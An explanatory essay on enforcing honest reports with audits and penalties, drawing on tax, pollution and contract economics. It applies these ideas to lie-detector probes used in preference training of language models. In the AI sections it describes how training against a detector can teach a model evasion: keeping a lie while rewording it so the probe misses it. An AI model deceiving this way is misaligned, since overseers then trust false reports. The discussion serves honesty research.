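# Enforcing honest reports with audits, penalties and lie detectors

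## What it means to enforce honesty by checking

Enforcing honest reports means getting the truth from someone who knows more than the person asking and who could gain by lying. The income tax return is the standard case. A plumber who takes part of his pay in cash knows what he earned last year, and the tax office does not. Suppose he earned 60,000 and declares 45,000. The office could go through his bank statements and call his customers until it found the missing 15,000, but that would take an inspector several days, and the office receives millions of returns. So it inspects only a minority of returns and fines people whose figures turn out to be false. If inspections are frequent enough and fines heavy enough, the plumber expects to lose at least as much by lying as he gains, and he declares the full amount.

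A language model can be in the same position as the plumber. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 cases like this one. A model answers questions for the company behind an entertainment app. An internal log in its instructions records that a faulty filter recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users on 1 September. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. One answer admits the incident. The other denies it and adds that usage is up 12% this month. Someone who has not read the log cannot tell which answer is true, and may well prefer the one with good news. A trusted reviewer who reads the log can tell at once, but her time costs money and there are tens of thousands of answers to check.

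The tax return and the model's answer are both *reports*, meaning statements by an agent about something only the agent knows. This is slightly idealised, because anyone who makes the effort can consult the invoices or the log. The problem is interesting because checking takes effort; otherwise the office would check everyone.

The plumber knows his own income, so it is clear what would count as a lie about it. Lying is harder to define for a model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or might have picked up a reflex with no belief behind it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges that it is still debated whether language models have beliefs. Its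 test treats a model as having a belief when the model's answers to several related questions agree. Cundy and Gleave avoid the issue by counting an answer as deceptive when the earlier context of the conversation directly contradicts it, so the reviewer needs the log but no theory of the model's mind. Their definition leaves out answers that mislead without stating anything false.

### Audits and detectors

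An *audit* is a costly check that reveals whether a report is true. In the economic model that made the idea standard, Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, assumes that when verification takes place, the uninformed party learns the facts "without error". Real inspectors make mistakes, and Townsend contrasts his assumption with the work of contemporaries who allowed for faulty observation. Under his assumption, an audit exposes a false report however it is worded. Once the inspector has the bank statements open, he will see that the plumber's figure of 45,000 is wrong, so the plumber can only hope that nobody audits him.

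A *lie detector*, in the sense used for language models, is a classifier that scores how likely an answer is to be deceptive. It detects signs that tend to accompany lies and does not establish the truth. Cooney and colleagues compare a second model that reads the tested model's written reasoning, a classifier that uses the probabilities the tested model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked follow-up questions, and *probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. The training experiments usually use probes.

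*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes a simple way to make a probe. Researchers feed the model one statement at a time, record the activations at a chosen layer over the last word or word-fragment, label each record "true" or "false", and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The probe is only as good as the link between the pattern it finds and what its maker wanted to detect. The paper recounts how one early probe, trained on plain affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing "not". It could have learned from examples like "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" and then misjudged "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". Levinstein and Herrmann, who exposed the failure, concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training examples but not elsewhere.

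Nobody was trying to fool that probe. Probes become less reliable when someone is trying to fool them, or when a training process favours outputs that get past them. Activations depend on the text, so a different wording of the same lie produces different activations, and some wordings may lack the pattern the probe relies on. *Evasion* means continuing to lie while lowering the chance of being caught. A liar can evade a perfect audit only by lowering the odds of being selected for one, but can evade a detector by changing how the lie is told.

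Two rates describe how well a detector works. The *true positive rate*, written τ, is the share of lies that it flags. The *false positive rate*, written φ, is the share of truthful reports that it flags. If a detector flags 80 of 100 lies and 1 of 100 truthful reports, τ is 80% and φ is 1%. The detector gives each report a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging it. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful reports. If every flagged report goes to the expensive reviewer, false positives cost money as well as being unfair.

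These rates are a different kind of quantity from the tax office's inspection rate. An office that draws one return in ten at random inspects one in ten whatever the plumber writes. But a τ of 80% holds for the lies it was measured on, and if the lies change, τ changes too, even though the detector is the same.

Many schemes combine detectors with audits. A detector takes little effort to run, so it screens every answer, and a reviewer audits the ones it flags. A reliable reviewer catches every flagged lie, so the main weakness is that the detector may fail to flag some lies. A tax office that audits the returns that look odd has the same weakness, because taxpayers who know what the office finds odd will file returns that look ordinary.

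### How a model learns from preferences

Where such a check could act on a language model depends on how developers shape the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. First, developers take a network that has learned to continue text from the internet and fine-tune it on worked examples until it reliably answers questions. Second, labellers compare two answers to each of many prompts and mark the better one. The developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. Third, the developers use reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the *policy*, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's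 parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

This training relies on which answers labellers marked as better, not on which answers are true. If labellers cannot see the log and like the cheerful denial, the reward model learns to score cheerful denials highly, and the policy learns to write them. In that sense, the labels create the gain from lying, much as the tax rate creates the plumber's. A developer can therefore check answers during labelling and make sure that any lie the check catches is rated below the truthful answer it is compared with.

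Lambert stresses that the reward model is at best a stand-in for what people want, and that training against it too hard produces answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore restrain the policy with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities for its answers move away from those of a fixed reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first step. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a single high-scoring response. The choice of reference model also matters for honesty, since a policy kept close to an honest model has less room to drift into lying.

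Training methods also differ in whose answers they use. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is *on-policy*, meaning it trains the policy on its own fresh answers. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If one answer happens to contain an odd phrase and earns a high score because of it, that phrase becomes a little more common after the update. Later groups then contain more of it, so training reinforces it further, even if nobody intends this.

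Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which in its basic form is *off-policy*, meaning that it trains on answers written beforehand. Without a separate reward model, it uses stored pairs of answers to shift the policy so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison with the reference builds in the KL constraint. An on-policy method can find and exploit a detector's blind spot that the stored answers barely touch. DPO has much less opportunity to do so because it never scores the policy's new answers during training.

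### From Becker to SOLiD

The economic study of the subject goes back to Becker (1968), *Crime and Punishment*, which treated an offender as an ordinary decision-maker who breaks the law when he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. Fleury (2019), *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises the argument: because catching people costs money, society has to choose both how severely to punish and how often to convict, and the best choice leaves some crime in place. The essay, which Becker (1974) reprinted in a volume on the economics of crime, covers tax evasion along with robbery and murder, and lists "lie-detecting" with fingerprinting and wiretapping among the technologies that make convictions cheaper. In 1979 Townsend turned from crimes to reports, and asked what contract two parties should sign when only one of them will know the outcome unless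 somebody pays to verify it. Other economists developed the theory of audits further in the 1980s, including Border and Sobel in 1987 and Mookherjee and Png in 1989. Machine learning researchers took a different approach much later. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to tell true statements from false ones by a language model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not rely on features of one subject. Others found simpler probes that could do the same, and in 2025 Cundy and Gleave used one in preference training, in a scheme called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), where the probe's output determines which answers a trusted labeller reviews.

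### What a penalty on detected lies can produce

Suppose the developers of the app's assistant now penalise every lie that their detector catches, and train the model until its behaviour settles. The officer asks again about unusual incidents. The model may admit what happened on 1 September, which is *honesty*, the intended result. Or it may deny the incident as flatly as before, which is *open lying*. The detector flags some of these denials and misses others, and the model keeps producing them because the reward for the missed ones outweighs the penalties for the flagged ones. The plumber does the same when fines are low and inspectors scarce. The third possibility is *evasion*, in which the model still conceals the incident but changes how it does so. It might write that an initial review suggests the filter worked as designed in early September. That is as false as the flat denial, but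 the detector may score it as harmless if it was trained on flat denials.

Cundy and Gleave similarly sort their models' answers into truthful ones, lies that a detector catches and lies that it misses. A missed lie doesn't prove evasion, because a detector with a τ of 80% misses one ordinary lie in five even if no model has adapted to it. A model is evading the detector when the miss rate rises because its lies have changed.

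Honesty and evasion look alike to a developer who watches only the detector, because in both cases it stops flagging answers. Open lying keeps getting flagged, so the developer will notice that failure, which is easier to fix, but may mistake evasion, which is worse, for success. To tell honesty from evasion, the developer has to audit some of the answers that the detector did not flag.

A truthful answer does not show whether the speaker would have told the truth without a check. One plumber declares his full income because he fears the inspector, and another would declare it anyway. The tax office has little reason to care which it is dealing with, as long as the inspections continue. An AI developer usually does have a reason to care, because the penalties act on the model during training, and the model is then used to answer questions that no reviewer will ever see. *Genuine honesty*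 is truthful reporting that persists where no check would catch a lie. Either plumber would answer truthfully when checked, so truthful answers to the questions that the check covers do not establish genuine honesty. To test for it, the developer must ask the model questions on which a lie would go unpunished, and must know the right answers from another source.

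## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

A tax office that wants the plumber to declare his cash income can adjust how often it audits and how much a caught liar loses. Assume for now that audits never err and that the plumber is *risk-neutral*, meaning that he cares only about his average gain or loss. Let g be what he gains from an uncaught lie compared with telling the truth. Let p be the *audit rate*, the probability that the office audits his return. Let L be how much worse off a caught liar is than an uncaught one. L includes g, because the office collects the unpaid tax along with any fine.

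Compared with telling the truth, an uncaught lie leaves him better off by g, and a caught lie changes his position by g − L. On average, then, lying brings him

(1 − p)g + p(g − L) = g − pL.

He does at least as well by telling the truth when this amount is zero or less, which gives the *deterrence condition*:

pL ≥ g.

Suppose g is 100 and L is 500, so a caught liar repays the 100 and pays a fine of 400. The office must then audit at least 100/500, or 20%, of returns. If it raises L to 1,000, an audit rate of 10% is enough. With each audit costing 20, this cuts the average audit cost per return from 4 to 2.

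| Loss if caught (L) | Audit rate needed | Audit cost per return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 20 |
| 500 | 20% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.20 |

In the first row, the office recovers the unpaid tax but adds no fine. A liar who is caught is then no worse off than if he had reported honestly, so the office has to audit everyone. Further down the table, each doubling of L saves less. For an office with a million returns, doubling L from 500 to 1,000 saves 2 million, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 saves only 100,000.

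The table also uses the same g for everyone. With L at 500 and audits at 20%, a taxpayer who would gain 150 by lying will still lie. The office can set p and L for the largest gain it expects, or it can accept some lies from the people who would gain the most.

### Rare audits and heavy penalties

A risk-neutral liar cares only about the product pL, and only p costs the office money. Becker made the same argument about crime in general. Suppose a government cuts the probability of conviction by some percentage and raises the punishment enough to keep the product the same. Risk-neutral offenders commit as many crimes as before and suffer as much punishment in total, but the police and courts cost less. The cheapest policy is therefore to push the probability as close to zero as possible and make the punishment enormous. If offenders dislike risk, the swap also reduces the number of crimes,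 which strengthens the case for it.

Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely. Hiring more police visibly raises public spending, while harsher sentences have no obvious cost, so political pressure favours harsher sentences.

But Becker didn't think real offenders fitted the assumption. People with judicial experience commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and the data he cited on American felonies supported this view. In his model, that is true only of offenders who like risk, and a rare, heavy punishment deters them less than a frequent, moderate one with the same average. So the advice to audit almost nobody depends on an assumption about attitudes to risk that the main evidence in his own essay counts against.

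### What limits the penalty

Even for risk-neutral liars, several things limit how large L can be. The most obvious is that people can't pay more than they have. If the plumber's savings and the proceeds of the lie total 250, a fine cannot push L above 250. The audit rate must then be at least 40%, so audits cost at least 8 per return.

Prison can punish someone who has no money left, but it is an expensive way to raise L. Becker points out that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection, since someone else receives the money, whereas prisons need guards and buildings. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, treats the choice between a fine and a prison term as one of its basic questions.

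Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, gives a different reason for restraint. A thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Stigler argues that penalties must deter people from larger offences as well as from offending at all, which economists call *marginal deterrence*. Setting the maximum penalty for every offence removes marginal deterrence, because worse offences can't be punished more heavily.

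A fixed penalty gives someone who lies on a report no reason to keep the lie small. Suppose the office audits 10% of returns and a caught liar loses 1,000 whatever the size of the lie. The expected penalty is 100, so a plumber who would gain 90 by lying tells the truth. If he could gain 120, he would lie, and he might as well tell a lie worth 500, because the penalty is the same. Setting the penalty at ten times the gain avoids this, since 10% audits then deter lies of every size, as long as the liar has enough wealth to pay. For lies whose penalty would exceed his total wealth, the office has to raise the audit rate instead.

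Becker argued that a lawmaker who can choose both the probability and the severity of punishment will often want to raise both for more harmful crimes. His figures for seven American felonies in 1960 roughly fit this argument, since the more serious crimes tended to carry both a higher chance of conviction and a longer sentence. When something outside the lawmaker's control fixes the probability, Becker agreed with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is.

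People may also refuse to impose an extreme penalty. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for less serious offences even while it was law. Such refusals undo the saving from auditing fewer returns. In the last row of the table, L is 10,000 and the office audits 1% of returns. If tribunals let off half of the liars whom the audits expose, the probability of punishment falls to 0.5% and the expected loss falls from 100 to 50, so lying is profitable again. The office would have done better with a penalty that tribunals were willing to impose.

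When the check makes mistakes, heavy penalties also punish innocent people, which Stigler says is harmful in itself and weakens deterrence. Language models pose a further problem, because training changes a model through the penalties it actually incurs, and it may hardly ever incur a huge but very rare one.

### Taxpayers who dislike risk

Most people are not risk-neutral about large sums. A *risk-averse* person turns down a bet that breaks even on average. Lying when pL exactly equals g is such a bet, so he is still deterred when pL is slightly below g.

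Suppose, for example, that the plumber keeps 1,000 if he is honest and that his satisfaction grows with the square root of his income, a common textbook way to represent risk aversion. With g at 100 and L at 500, he ends up with 1,100 if nobody audits him and 600 if the office catches him. Honesty is then the better choice once p reaches about 17.8%, slightly below the 20% that a risk-neutral plumber would require. Risk aversion lowers the required audit rate more when the penalty comes close to ruining the liar. With L at 1,000, a caught liar is left with only 100, and the required rate is about 6.7%, compared with 10% for a risk-neutral plumber.

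Becker's rare, heavy penalties save on audits, but fines below the maximum can be best when offenders are risk-averse, as Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1979 (cited in Garvie and Keeler, 1994). Some people will offend whatever the fine is, and a small chance of ruin burdens them even in years when they aren't caught. A society that cares at all about their welfare has to weigh that burden against the savings on audits.

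The plumber can also choose how much to hide. Allingham and Sandmo built their 1972 model of tax evasion around this choice, and the review *An Evasive Topic* takes their model as the starting point for later theory. The taxpayer decides how much of his income to declare, knowing that an audit will expose the rest. The stakes on the first small sum are so low that risk aversion hardly matters, and he hides it whenever pL is less than g for that sum. As he hides more, the possible loss grows and bothers him more, until he stops. A risk-neutral taxpayer in the same position would hide everything.

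When people can lie by as little as they like, risk aversion reduces how much they hide but does not make it safe to audit less than the deterrence condition requires. When the report is a yes or no, as with the question about the app's faulty filter, small lies are impossible, so fewer audits can deter a risk-averse agent.

Allingham and Sandmo could not say whether a higher tax rate would increase evasion, because it has two opposing effects in their model. The first is that the taxpayer gains more by lying, while the penalty, which they based on hidden income, stays the same. Suppose the plumber hides 15,000 and a caught evader has to hand over 80% of hidden income, including the tax, so that L is 12,000. At a tax rate of 40%, he gains 6,000 by lying, and the office needs an audit rate of 50% to deter him. At a tax rate of 50%, he gains 7,500 and L is still 12,000, so the office needs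 an audit rate of 62.5%. The second effect is that the higher tax makes him poorer, and in their model poorer people are usually less willing to take a given risk.

Yitzhaki observed in 1974 that many countries base the penalty on the unpaid tax instead. If a caught evader must pay twice the tax he evaded, L is 12,000 at the lower tax rate and 15,000 at the higher one. The gain rises in the same proportion, so the required audit rate is 50% in both cases. The higher tax rate then affects evasion only by making the taxpayer poorer, and the model predicts that this reduces evasion. Most of the evidence contradicts this prediction. The correction is still useful to someone designing a scheme because it shows that a penalty tied to the gain changes along with it, which a penalty tied to something else may not do.

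A bigger problem with the model is that, at the audit rates and fines tax offices actually use, it predicts far more evasion than they find. Either people are more honest than the model assumes, or something other than audits keeps them from evading.

### Tax returns in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment that bears on both possibilities, using a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

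In the thorough audits, the share of income that people had hidden depended almost entirely on whether a third party also reported it to the tax authority, as employers do with wages. According to the 2010 working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but on 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, the overall evasion rate was only about 2%.

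A third-party report acts as a nearly free audit of every return. The authority compares the report with the return, and a taxpayer who understates his wages can expect it to notice. With p close to 1, the deterrence condition holds even if the fine is small. The plumber's cash customers file no reports, so for him p is the ordinary audit rate. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, credits the low overall rate of evasion to third-party reporting more than to moral reluctance to cheat.

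The contrast is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned a kind of income, and those who choose self-employment may differ from employees in other ways. The audits and letters are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In the working paper, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that people declared substantially more self-reported income after an audit. The letters also had a significant effect, which was larger when they stated a higher probability of audit. Taxpayers respond to the audit rate they expect, so an office can increase compliance by announcing audits as well as by carrying them out.

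Taxpayers declared well over half of the income that no third party reported. A risk-neutral person facing a low audit rate would have declared none of it. Risk aversion, an exaggerated fear of audits, or honesty could explain the difference. The headline figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Pollution reports in Gujarat

The Danish authority checked people who reported on themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied professionals in the Indian state of Gujarat who were supposed to report on someone else. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. Here the auditor is the agent who might lie, so the board needs a way to check him.

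The board could strip a dishonest auditor of his certificate and void his reports on other plants. But almost nobody checked the readings, so p was close to zero and the expected penalty, pL, was small even though L was large. Auditors also had a good reason to lie, since the plants chose and paid them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

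The experiment covered 473 plants and placed about half under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these visits. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

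Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. For dust in boiler smoke, auditors had placed 73% of these plants in a narrow band just under the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% there and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%. About six months after the last audit visit, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

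Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the repeat visits. The package changed every term in the deterrence condition at once. Random assignment and central pay reduced g, because a lenient report no longer won the auditor more business. The repeat visits raised p. Better pay may have raised L by giving auditors more to lose, and the accuracy bonus certainly did. There is some separate evidence for the bonus, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But it began at the same time for everyone under the new rules, so attributing the jump to the bonus assumes that nothing else changed for them then.

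The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of the dust readings in the band just under the limit, where the engineers found 14%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firms reported high readings where engineers might check them and flattering ones where nobody would, so the researchers could rule out the idea that the reform had simply attracted more honest people. Tentative evidence suggests that this changed when the engineers began visiting plants under the old rules too. Firms that had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at those plants, apparently because they realised someone might check there as well.

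## Choosing which reports to check and committing to it

A tax office that audits returns at random ignores the information in them. Nobody understates their income by reporting a high figure, so the office can leave high figures alone and concentrate on low ones. Townsend (1979) studied which reports a checker should promise to verify if it can commit in advance, and found that the best arrangement resembles an ordinary loan.

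### Why a loan has a fixed repayment

Suppose a baker borrows 80 to open a shop. A year later the shop has earned 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200, each equally likely, and only the baker knows which. The bank can find out by paying an accountant 10 to go through the books. Before lending, the two sign a contract that states, for every figure the baker might report, whether the bank will send the accountant and how much the baker will pay. Assume the bank either always audits a given figure or never does (economists call these *deterministic* audits), and both sides care only about their average payoff. The bank will lend if it expects to get its 80 back after paying for audits.

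The baker must owe the same amount on every figure that the bank does not audit. If he owed 100 after reporting 160 but only 90 after reporting 120, he would report 120 in both cases and the bank would not find out. So there is one fixed repayment, D, for all unaudited figures. A baker who has earned less than D can't pay it, so he needs some other figure to report, and the bank has to audit that figure or bakers who had earned more would report it too. When the baker has earned more than D, an audit is pointless, because he owes D whatever the books show.

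When the shop has earned less than D, the bank should take all the earnings. The more the bank collects in bad years, the lower it can set D, and a lower D leaves fewer outcomes that require an audit.

With these numbers, D is 100. The bank collects 40, 80 or 100, which averages 84, and it audits two outcomes in five at an average cost of 4, so it nets the 80 it needs. With fewer audits, it would fall short. If it audited only reports of 40, D could be no higher than 80, and the bank would net 70.

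This is a debt contract, with bankruptcy serving as the audit. When the borrower says he can't pay, an accountant checks his books and the lender takes what he has, up to the debt plus any penalty the contract allows. Suppose a baker owes 100. If he has earned 160, he can pay the 100 and keep 60. Claiming to have earned only 40 wouldn't help him, because the accountant would find the 160 and the lender would take the 100 plus any penalty. If he has earned 80, he loses all of it whether he reports 80 or 40, so he doesn't gain by lying in that case either.

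If the bank instead asked for a share of the earnings, each reported figure would lead to a different payment, so the bank would have to audit every report at a cost of 10. It would then need a 75% share to break even. On average, the baker would keep 30, compared with 36 under the debt contract, because the bank would spend 6 more on audits.

Townsend's borrower was risk-averse, and a good contract leaves such a borrower something to live on in bad years. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, assumed that both borrower and lender are risk-neutral and showed that the best contract is then the standard debt contract, in which the lender takes everything after a default. They also found that borrowers invest less than they would if lenders could see returns for free.

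### Auditing low reports at random

The bank in this example audits more than it needs to. In a simpler version, the shop earns either 40 or 160, and the baker owes 40 after a bad year and 100 after a good one. If he hides a good year, he keeps 120 when nobody audits him and nothing when the bank catches him. If he tells the truth, he keeps 60. An uncaught lie gains him 60, and getting caught loses him the 120 he would have kept, so by the deterrence condition the bank needs to audit only half of the low reports.

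Townsend recognised that random verification could beat his deterministic contract. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) develops the theory for a principal who wants to extract as much as possible from someone whose wealth he cannot see. In the best schemes, he audits at random, and the probability of an audit falls as reported wealth rises. He also gives money back to people he audits and finds truthful.

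Paying people when an audit confirms their report reduces the number of audits needed, even if the scheme already makes lying unprofitable. Suppose the bank wants to leave the baker 20 on average after a bad year. It could charge 20 instead of 40 on every low report. A baker who hid a good year and escaped an audit would then keep 140, and the bank would have to audit about 57% of low reports to deter him. Alternatively, it could keep charging 40 and refund the whole amount whenever an audit confirms a low report. With audits at 50%, an honest baker still keeps 20 on average, and 50% is still enough to deter lying. The refund requires fewer audits because, unlike the lower charge, it doesn't benefit liars who escape an audit.

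The refund exposes a risk-averse baker to risk he dislikes, since he gets it only if the bank audits him. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, studied a risk-averse agent and still found that the best schemes use random audits and reward people whose reports prove true. A small gamble barely hurts such a person, and even a small refund makes lying less attractive.

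### Allocating a hospital without money

Sometimes payments and fines aren't available. For example, two mayors may each want the government to build a hospital in their town, and each knows better than the government how much use it would get. The government can commission a study that reveals how much a town would really use the hospital, but the worst it can do to a lying mayor is to build the hospital elsewhere. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied problems of this kind in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014).

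A caught liar therefore loses only what the lie would have won him, so L equals g. The deterrence condition then requires the government to check every claim that would win the hospital, unless the mayor would have won it whatever he said, so the government can save on checking winning claims only in those cases.

The best rule names one favoured town in advance and sets a threshold. If the other mayor's claim is below the threshold, the favoured town gets the hospital without a study. If it is above the threshold, the government studies whichever town has the higher claim and builds there if the study confirms the claim.

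Suppose each town's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a study costs 8, and the government favours the northern town. The government should set the threshold at a southern claim of 40. If it builds in the north without asking, it gets 50 on average. If the southern claim is exactly 40, studying and then building in the better town also gets it 50 on average: 58 from the town minus 8 for the study. Any higher southern claim makes the study worthwhile.

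| Rule | How often the government pays for a study | Average value after study costs |
|---|---|---|
| Build in the north without asking | Never | 50 |
| Always study the higher claim | Always | 58.7 |
| Favour the north, with a threshold of 40 | 60% of the time | 60.8 |

Neither mayor can gain by lying. A southern mayor whose town is worth 30 loses if he says so, and he also loses if he claims 90, because that triggers a study. The northern mayor wins whatever he says if the southern claim is low, but if it is high, he wins only if a study confirms his own claim. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no other scheme does better, however many rounds of questions and checks it has. They also proved that every optimal scheme amounts to a random choice among optimal rules of this form.

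If the government could also fine a liar, it could study fewer claims. If the fine were worth a quarter of the hospital's value to the mayor, L would be 1.25 times g, and the government would need to do only 80% of the studies that the basic rule requires.

Under this rule, other things equal, the government should favour the town that is more expensive to study, because it checks the favoured town least. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this gives every agent an incentive to raise the cost of checking him if doing so would make him the favoured one. A mayor might keep messy records, for example. This is a form of evasion even though the study itself never errs, and the model rules it out only by assuming that the cost is fixed.

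*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) extends the principle to decisions that depend on several people's information, such as a chief executive weighing an investment on the advice of board members whose divisions stand to gain or lose. In the best scheme, each member either casts a vote, which gets a standard weight, or makes a specific claim about how much is at stake. The executive discounts each specific claim by the cost of verifying it, then adds up the votes and discounted claims. She verifies only the *decisive* claims, those without which the decision would have gone the other way.

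Erlanson and Kleiner also note that such a scheme penalizes only people who lie, and that nobody lies under it. The designer can therefore threaten the harshest penalty available without ever imposing it. This reasoning depends on audits never accusing an honest person.

### Grading people on their own word

The government had only one hospital to give away, but a teacher who asks students to mark their own home exams can give every student a grade, so the students are not competing. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) ask how few students the teacher needs to retest in class. They require that truth-telling be every student's best choice whatever the others do, and that honest students never get a lower grade than they deserve. Some honest students may get a higher one, and the average excess is the scheme's *bias*.

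Their solution uses a cutoff, γ. Anyone who claims γ or less gets a grade of γ with no retest. Anyone who claims more gets the grade she claims, but the teacher may retest her, and a student whose result differs from her claim gets the lowest grade the rules allow, −ξ. The teacher chooses the probability q of retesting a claim t so that a liar expects exactly γ:

(1 − q)t − qξ = γ, which gives q = (t − γ)/(t + ξ).

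With a cutoff of 50 and a lowest grade of zero, she retests 37.5% of the students who claim 80 and half of those who claim 100. If she can give a grade of −100, she needs to retest only about 17% of those who claim 80. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a lie earns 50 on average and every honest student gets at least 50.

The drawback is that a student who deserves 20 also gets 50. A lower cutoff reduces this bias but requires more retests, and every scheme that meets the requirements has this trade-off. Under any such scheme, the weakest student could tell the lie that earns the highest grade on average, so the scheme must give her at least that average for telling the truth. No student's grade can therefore be lower than that average. To keep every lie from earning more than this minimum on average, the teacher must use at least the retest probabilities in the formula.

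How well this works depends on how many people are near the bottom. Meir and colleagues calculate that, for the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, retesting 20% of students keeps the average bias below 5% of the grade. They also apply the rule to American tax brackets from 2013, treating the share of income that a person may keep as the grade. With a cutoff of 60%, the authority audits 30% of people and the bias is zero, because everyone's true rate already lets them keep at least 60%. With a cutoff of 75%, which caps the tax rate at 25%, it audits 14.6%, and people keep on average 0.3 percentage points more than they should. In both cases anyone caught cheating loses their entire income, a penalty that few tax authorities could impose.

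The teacher doesn't need to know the distribution in advance. She can set each student's cutoff from what the other students report, so that no student influences their own cutoff. With 100 students, this adds at most one point to the average bias.

A retest is rarely exact, though. An honest student who deserves 60 may score 52 on a bad day, and the cutoff rule would then punish her for lying. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that an honest student get at least what she deserves on average, not every time. They also replace the penalty for mismatches with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a student the highest average reward when she states her true expected score.

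In the simplest version, a student who claims t has a t per cent chance of being retested. If she isn't retested, she gets t + 25. If she is, she gets twice her retest score minus 75, whatever she claimed, so the teacher never has to decide whether she lied. A student who deserves 60 and claims 60 gets 61 on average. If she claims 80, she averages 57, because the higher unchecked grade doesn't make up for the more frequent retests. If she claims 100, she averages 45.

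This scoring scheme requires many more retests than the cutoff rule. If students' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the teacher retests half of them and overgrades by 8.3 points on average. With exact retests and the same lowest grade of −75, the cutoff rule would produce the same bias while retesting about 11% of students. More elaborate versions of the scoring scheme can reduce the bias further if the teacher may give very negative grades. Meir and colleagues have not proved that these schemes are the best possible. They conjecture that if negative grades are forbidden, no scheme does better than a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

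They also describe a scheme that needs no retests in equilibrium if the teacher knows exactly how many students are at each level. If more students claim a level than belong there, she retests everyone at the highest level where this happens. They admit that this is a toy scheme, because teachers do not have that information.

### When the best scheme relies on misreporting

All these designers looked only at schemes that make truth-telling the best choice. The usual justification is the *revelation principle*, which holds that any outcome a scheme can achieve can also be achieved by one in which agents report truthfully. Suppose a tax office knows that everyone underreports their income by 10% and sets its rates accordingly. It could instead ask for true incomes, subtract the 10% itself and apply the same rates. Every taxpayer would pay the same tax as before, and none would gain by underreporting.

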